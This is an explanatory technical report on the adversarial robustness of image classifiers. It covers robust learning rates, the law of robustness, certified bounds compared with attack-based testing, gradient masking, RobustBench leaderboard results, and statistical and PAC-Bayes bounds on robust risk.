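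The dual VC dimension no longer affects the number of examples, but it still affects the number of models. Montasser proved that this is unavoidable in general. For every $d$, there are classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ on which any learner that calls the minimizer fewer than $d^*$ times can have a robust risk above 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. For $d=10$, a learner may therefore need 2,047 calls, whereas in ordinary learning a majority vote of three models achieves the optimal rate.

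The proof shows that with fewer than $d^*$ models, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels to which each returned model assigns the same label. No rule for combining the models' predictions, whether a vote or something else, can then classify both inputs correctly. The result assumes that the learner can access the class only through the minimizer, so a method that uses the structure of a particular class may need fewer calls.

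### Reconciling the rates with earlier findings

The 2026 rates are consistent with the results of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers on $k$ inputs have a VC dimension of about $k$, so the worst-case number of examples is proportional to $k$ with or without an adversary. The Gaussian data are much easier, requiring one example for ordinary learning and a number proportional to $\sqrt k$ for robust learning at a fixed radius. The adversary therefore makes the Gaussian data harder to learn, but not harder than the worst case for ordinary learning. With 3,072 inputs and all constants set to 1, the Gaussian data require 1 example for ordinary learning and 55 for robust learning, compared with 3,072 in the worst case.

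The theorem is also compatible with the large generalization gaps of adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training returns one network, and a single robust minimizer can fail even when a vote succeeds. The VC dimension of a large network also far exceeds CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee even for a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether votes over adversarially trained networks would generalize better or reduce robust overfitting.

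### Why a rate is not a risk certificate

The bound $60d/m$ is unusually explicit for a result of this kind, but it requires many examples. With $d=1{,}000$, it is vacuous until $m$ exceeds 60,000, and guaranteeing an expected robust risk of at most 10% takes 600,000 examples. The constant 60 is chosen to work for every $d$. Solving the proof's final inequality directly for $d=1{,}000$ gives at most about 32,300 errors, which roughly halves the number of examples needed.

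The problem is far worse for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy's smallest network has a VC dimension of at most 26 million, and at that value the bound would stay vacuous up to about 1.6 billion images. Their PAC-Bayes bounds covered only ordinary risk, but they avoided this problem because they depended on the weights that training had found rather than on everything the architecture could represent.

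The count also assumes that every fitted model correctly classifies all perturbations of its training examples, which adversarial training cannot guarantee for a neural network. A rate describes how the number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the hypothesis class, but certifying a particular model's risk requires computing a numerical bound for that model.

### The law of robustness

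The worst-case rates compare a learner with the best classifier in a class of limited complexity. Large networks can also fit noisy labels exactly, and other research has studied how smooth they can be when they do. Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for a broad family of distributions. Under this law, a model that fits $m$ noisy examples in $k$ dimensions with a bounded Lipschitz constant needs at least about $mk$ parameters, though far fewer are enough if the model need not be smooth. Wu et al. extended this line of work to all distributions of bounded inputs and showed that the Lipschitz constant must be at least proportional to $m^{1/k}$.

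The law concerns smoothness on the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke described its connection to robust generalization as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for models that predict a number, with the squared error as the loss. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise in the labels, $L$ the model's Lipschitz constant and $\hat R(f)$ its ordinary training loss. Then

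$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-\hat R_{\text{rob}}(f)\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\hat R(f)}+Lb\Big)^2.$$

A smooth model that fits the noise in its training data has a small robust loss on that data and a larger one on new data. A perturbation of length $b$ can change the prediction by at most $Lb$, which limits the worst-case training loss. On new data, no model can have a loss below the noise variance $\sigma^2$, because the noise is unpredictable. If $\sigma^2=0.25$, the training loss is 0.01 and $Lb=0.1$, then the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{0.01}+0.1)^2=0.04$, so the robust generalization gap is at least $0.25-0.04=0.21$.

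More and colleagues then use Rademacher complexity to put an upper limit on this gap for functions with a given Lipschitz constant. The two limits are compatible only if $L$ is at least proportional to $m^{1/k}$, the same order that Wu et al. found without an adversary. For functions with a small robust loss, the limit on $L$ also depends on the adversary's radius.

For images, the general limit is very weak. With 50,000 images of 3,072 input values each, $m^{1/k}$ is about 1.004, and doubling it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. The inequality for the gap is more informative, but it requires noisy labels and a small $Lb$. It shows that fitting noise smoothly creates a robust generalization gap, but not that a smooth model with enough parameters avoids one.

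## How do certified bounds compare with testing by attack?

Someone who deploys a network wants to know how robust that particular network is, whereas theorems about sample size describe learning rules. The usual test is to attack the network on images it was not trained on and count the errors. This count gives a lower bound on the robust error on those images. Counting the images for which a certificate cannot rule out an error gives an upper bound.

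### Two counts on one test set

Fix a network, a perturbation set $B$ and a set of test inputs. The attack error is the share of inputs for which an attack finds a misclassified copy within $B$. The uncertified error is the share that the network either misclassifies or classifies correctly without a certificate. Then

$$\text{attack error}\ \le\ \text{robust error}\ \le\ \text{uncertified error}.$$

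The ordering holds for each input separately. An attack can find a misclassified copy of an input only if one exists, and an input with such a copy cannot have a valid certificate for the correct class.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports both certified and attack results for a set of seven-layer networks. Each student network learned from an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture, with interval propagation added to the student's training loss. The attack was AutoAttack, the radii are in the maximum norm, and all figures are percentages.

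| Data and radius | Teacher, attack error | Student, attack error | Student, uncertified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.17 | 5.36 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 27.59 | 31.61 | 34.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.01 | 63.31 | 64.16 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 66.84 | 68.86 | 71.81 |

For the student on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack found errors on 6,331 of the 6,416 test images without a certified correct prediction, so the two counts differ by 0.85 percentage points. The teacher's robust error could be anywhere from 58.01% to almost 100%, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The teacher may therefore be more robust than its student or much less robust.

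The two counts can also rank networks differently. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the same teacher and verifier, De Palma's training method gave a lower attack error than the paper's own method (30.03% against 31.62%) but a higher uncertified error (40.20% against 34.80%). Either network could have the lower true robust error.

### What makes each count loose

The attack error underestimates the true adversarial error when the search misses a harmful perturbation. The uncertified error overestimates it when a relaxation is too coarse, the verifier runs out of time, or randomized smoothing uses too few noise samples.

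Training affects both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, as the student's training put less weight on interval propagation, its accuracy under attack kept rising, while its certified accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply.

When only a quick verifier is practical, an attack can show how much more a slower one might certify. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify.

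A successful attack is conclusive evidence of an error, but a failed attack is much harder to interpret. In another experiment from the distillation paper, a student learned to match a robust teacher's outputs on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images only. The student classified 81.32% of unperturbed test images correctly, more than its teacher, but only 0.52% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its robust error on these images is therefore at least 99.48%, and no better attack or verifier could lower that figure.

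### Defences that seemed to work

Many published defences withstood the attacks in their own papers but failed against other attacks. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient that an attack follows, but the harmful perturbations still exist.

Attack error can fall without the network becoming more robust. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, so its robust risk stays the same. But the network now appears almost certain of every answer. This brings the cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified image so close to zero that a computer may round its gradient to exactly zero. When that happens, a gradient attack on that loss has no direction to move in, and the attack error falls.

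Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences of this type in 2018 under the name "obfuscated gradients". The gradients may be undefined, random, or too small or large to be useful. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports that many defences had unintentionally relied on obfuscated gradients, and that all of them were circumvented by adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. *Imbalanced Gradients* also describes a subtler cause of overestimated robustness, in which the gradient exists but one part of the loss dominates it and steers the attack's search in the wrong direction.

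Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make testing more uniform. It combines four attacks, including one that does not use gradients, and has no settings to tune. For almost every defence in a large comparison, it found more errors than the original paper had reported. But AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence being tested. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found several models that had seemed robust under AutoAttack but had almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks.

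The same paper describes a new case of gradient masking, in which a small convolutional network is placed in front of an image classifier. The combined model is differentiable throughout, so it lacks the obvious signs of masking, yet gradient attacks often failed against it. Attacks that use only the model's outputs can expose such masking, but they failed against a random ensemble of several of these models. AutoAttack's version for randomized models contains only gradient attacks, so it can miss the problem.

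### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes some types of defence that merely obstruct gradients, and it invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 models in July 2026. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Data, norm and radius | Models | Average under attack | Best under attack | Best model, no perturbation |
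|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44 | 75.28 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36 | 87.28 | 95.51 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 38 | 32.12 | 44.78 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69 | 62.12 | 78.80 |

A model from 2019 reached 59.53% in the first of these categories, so the best result has risen by almost 16 points since then. The newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024.

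All four leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their average values. Since this could also obstruct gradients, *MeanSparse* tests the method against an adaptive attack designed for it. The attack was stronger than ordinary projected gradient descent, but most of the method's benefit remained. The test used a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the leading models, so it supports their scores only indirectly.

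*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that its own attack matched AutoAttack on top RobustBench models. This agreement makes a simple failure of either attack less likely, but both could miss the same perturbations.

### Certified accuracy at the same radius

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the distillation paper's comparison is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant to 1. The best ReLU network reaches 35.84%. The leaderboard's best accuracy under attack is 75.28%, about 35 points above SortNet's certified accuracy.

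This gap is between different networks, so it does not measure how many adversarial examples AutoAttack misses. SortNet classifies only 54.84% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the leaderboard's best model, and a network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy on unperturbed images. Much of the gap therefore comes from the accuracy lost in making a network's robustness provable.

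SortNet would be the more robust of the two only if the leading model's true robust accuracy were below 54.84%. AutoAttack would then be missing harmful perturbations for more than a fifth of all test images. That seems unlikely for an adversarially trained network that many people have examined, but nobody has proved it false. The narrow range for the student network is only weak evidence here, because its training made it easy to analyse.

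In the $\ell_2$ norm at radius 0.5, the gap is smaller. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) certifies more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images with a classifier built from a diffusion model, while the best model on the leaderboard has 87.28% accuracy under attack. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 78.2%, but this figure is not a proven lower bound, because the method needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant near each image and uses an estimate instead. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large.

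For ImageNet, the leaderboard uses the maximum norm, while most certificates come from smoothing and use the $\ell_2$ norm. Changing each of the 150,528 colour values of a standard 224-by-224 image by 4/255 is a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length about 6.1. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* certified only 29% of images at a radius of 3, less than half that length.

### From test images to new images

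Both counts describe the test images only. To extend them to new inputs from the same distribution, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the network is fixed and $N$ test inputs have played no part in training or choosing it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ \hat u+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\hat u$ is the uncertified error on the test inputs. For 4,000 uncertified inputs out of 10,000 and $\delta=0.05$, this gives the earlier limit of about 0.412.

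The same calculation with the attack error $\hat a$ gives a bound in the opposite direction:

$$R_{\text{rob}}\ \ge\ \hat a-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Statistics can also give an upper bound on the attack error on new inputs, but the robust risk may be higher than that error. Testing on more images does not close this gap. If gradient masking makes an attack fail every time, the attack error is zero even on a million images, even if every image has a perturbation that causes a misclassification.

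Together, the two inequalities give a range for the robust risk. For the student network at 8/255, splitting $\delta=0.05$ evenly between them makes each margin 1.4 points. The robust risk then lies between 61.9% and 65.6% with 95% confidence, provided that nobody used the 10,000 images to tune the network. For the teacher, the lower limit is 56.6% and there is no useful upper limit.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose limit when errors are rare. The binomial distribution gives a tighter one, the largest $r$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat u\|r)\le\ln(1/\delta)/N$. For the student on MNIST at radius 0.1, whose uncertified error is 1.47%, the binomial limit is 1.8% and the Hoeffding limit is 2.7%. In the example with 4,000 uncertified inputs, both limits are 0.412.

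Each smoothing certificate has a small probability $\alpha$ of being wrong, so one adds $\alpha$ to the bound. A larger problem is that certification takes so much compute that researchers certify small samples. The 2025 paper on diffusion-denoised smoothing certified 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, with $\alpha=0.001$. The margin for 500 images is 5.5 points, so the bound on robust risk is $0.372+0.001+0.055=0.428$. For ImageNet, the paper used 100 images, which gives a margin of 12.2 points.

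In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certifying an image by ordinary smoothing took 14 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, 500 images take about two hours and 10,000 take 39 hours. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noise samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

The bound also requires that the network be chosen without using the test inputs. If one picks the best of $k$ networks on the same inputs, replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/k$ corrects for the choice. With 10,000 images and 98 candidates, as many as in the largest RobustBench category, the margin grows only from 1.2 to 1.9 points. This correction does not cover the case where researchers design new models after seeing how earlier ones did on the same public test images, as they have for years.

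### What PAC-Bayes adds to a test-set bound

A test-set bound corrected for choosing among $k$ networks already resembles a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior gives each network weight $1/k$, the posterior puts all its weight on the chosen network, and the KL divergence between them is $\ln k$, the same term that the correction adds. PAC-Bayes theory extends this to infinitely many networks and to any posterior over them.

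As a result, the same examples can train the model and certify it, which Mustafa and colleagues present as the purpose of their method. A test-set bound requires a finished network and held-out data.

The generality loosens the bound even when the posterior equals the prior. With 10,000 examples, an error of 0.4 and a KL divergence of zero, the Seeger form gives 0.420 instead of 0.412. Real posteriors differ from their priors, which loosens the bound further.

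The posterior can move only a limited distance from the prior before a test set gives the better bound. Suppose there are 50,000 labelled images. Holding out 10,000 gives the bound of 0.412 from the example. The alternative is to use all 50,000 for both training and the PAC-Bayes bound. If the posterior's average uncertified error on them is 0.39, the Seeger form stays below 0.412 only if the KL divergence is at most about 41. If the error is 0.30, the limit rises to about 1,330. Both limits are far below the KL divergence of 5,144 that Dziugaite and Roy measured for their best network on a much easier task.

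Learned priors keep the divergence small, but learning them also uses up data. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Mustafa and colleagues used 35,000 of the 50,000 training images to learn the prior. Certifying a single smoothed network on the other 15,000 would have taken much less computation than certifying 300 sampled networks.

The case for PAC-Bayes is stronger when labelled data are scarce. With 200 examples, holding out half for testing gives a bound 12 points above the test error. A PAC-Bayes bound that uses all 200, with a KL divergence of 2 and a training error of 0.30, is 14 points above the training error. PAC-Bayes would therefore be the better choice if training on twice as many examples lowered the error by more than about two points, which is plausible with so little data. But a divergence this small requires a prior already close to a good model.

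The bounds can be tight in practice when the prior is learned, since those of Mustafa and colleagues barely exceeded the certified error on held-out images. For ordinary risk, which assumes no adversary, bounds on trained networks have recently become much tighter. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) certifies an error of at most 12.4% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, without changing how the network is trained, but its bound for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 is vacuous.

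Applying PAC-Bayes theory to the results of an attack does not certify robustness either, so the 2021 bounds of Viallard and colleagues do not give an upper limit on robust risk.

### What all these methods assume

Attack tests, certified test error and PAC-Bayes bounds share several assumptions. Hanneke and Shaeiri state two of them in their definition of robust learning: the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the learner knows the perturbation set.

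The bound can fail if new inputs come from another distribution $D'$. However, the robust risk on $D'$ is at most the robust risk on $D$ plus the total-variation distance between the two distributions, so a distance of 0.1 would raise the bound from 0.412 to 0.512. In practice nobody knows this distance for a new camera or a new hospital, so the inequality mainly shows that a small shift can raise the bound only slightly.

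The choice of perturbation set matters just as much. An $\ell_2$ certificate with radius 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers changing one colour value by 127 steps out of 255. It covers brightening the entire image by 2 steps but not by 3, even though no viewer would notice either change. A certificate for 8/255 in the maximum norm covers changing every value by 8 steps but not changing a single value by 9. Neither certificate covers a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

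Robust risk also averages over inputs drawn from $D$, while a real attacker may pick the input. If 40% of images have a harmful perturbation and an attacker can choose among ten independent images, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is $1-0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. Even if the robust risk is 1%, an attacker choosing among a hundred independent images has a 63% chance of finding a vulnerable one.

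Single-input certificates offer some protection against such an attacker, because a system can refuse to act on any submitted image that lacks one. If a submitted image has a certificate with radius $b$, the network makes the same prediction for every image within that distance, so an attacker who changed the original by at most $b$ has not changed its prediction. But the attacker can still look for originals whose predictions are certified but wrong.

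### Recent advice on evaluation

Papers on certified training now often report accuracy on unperturbed images, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy side by side, as the distillation paper does. The gap between the last two is the share of images that the attack did not break and the verifier did not certify. For networks that verifiers cannot handle, *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* treats adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the architecture as crucial.

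*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, adds checks for masked gradients before the main attacks, one of which compares gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones. The paper also tests ten RobustBench models in three norms. Their robust accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 43.21% to 70.69% in the maximum norm, but testing in several norms exposed failures that a single norm had hidden.

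Bunzel recommends that papers also report the accuracy of a comparable undefended network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended models on RobustBench are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images than networks of the same or a similar architecture without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the average drop is 17.47 points.
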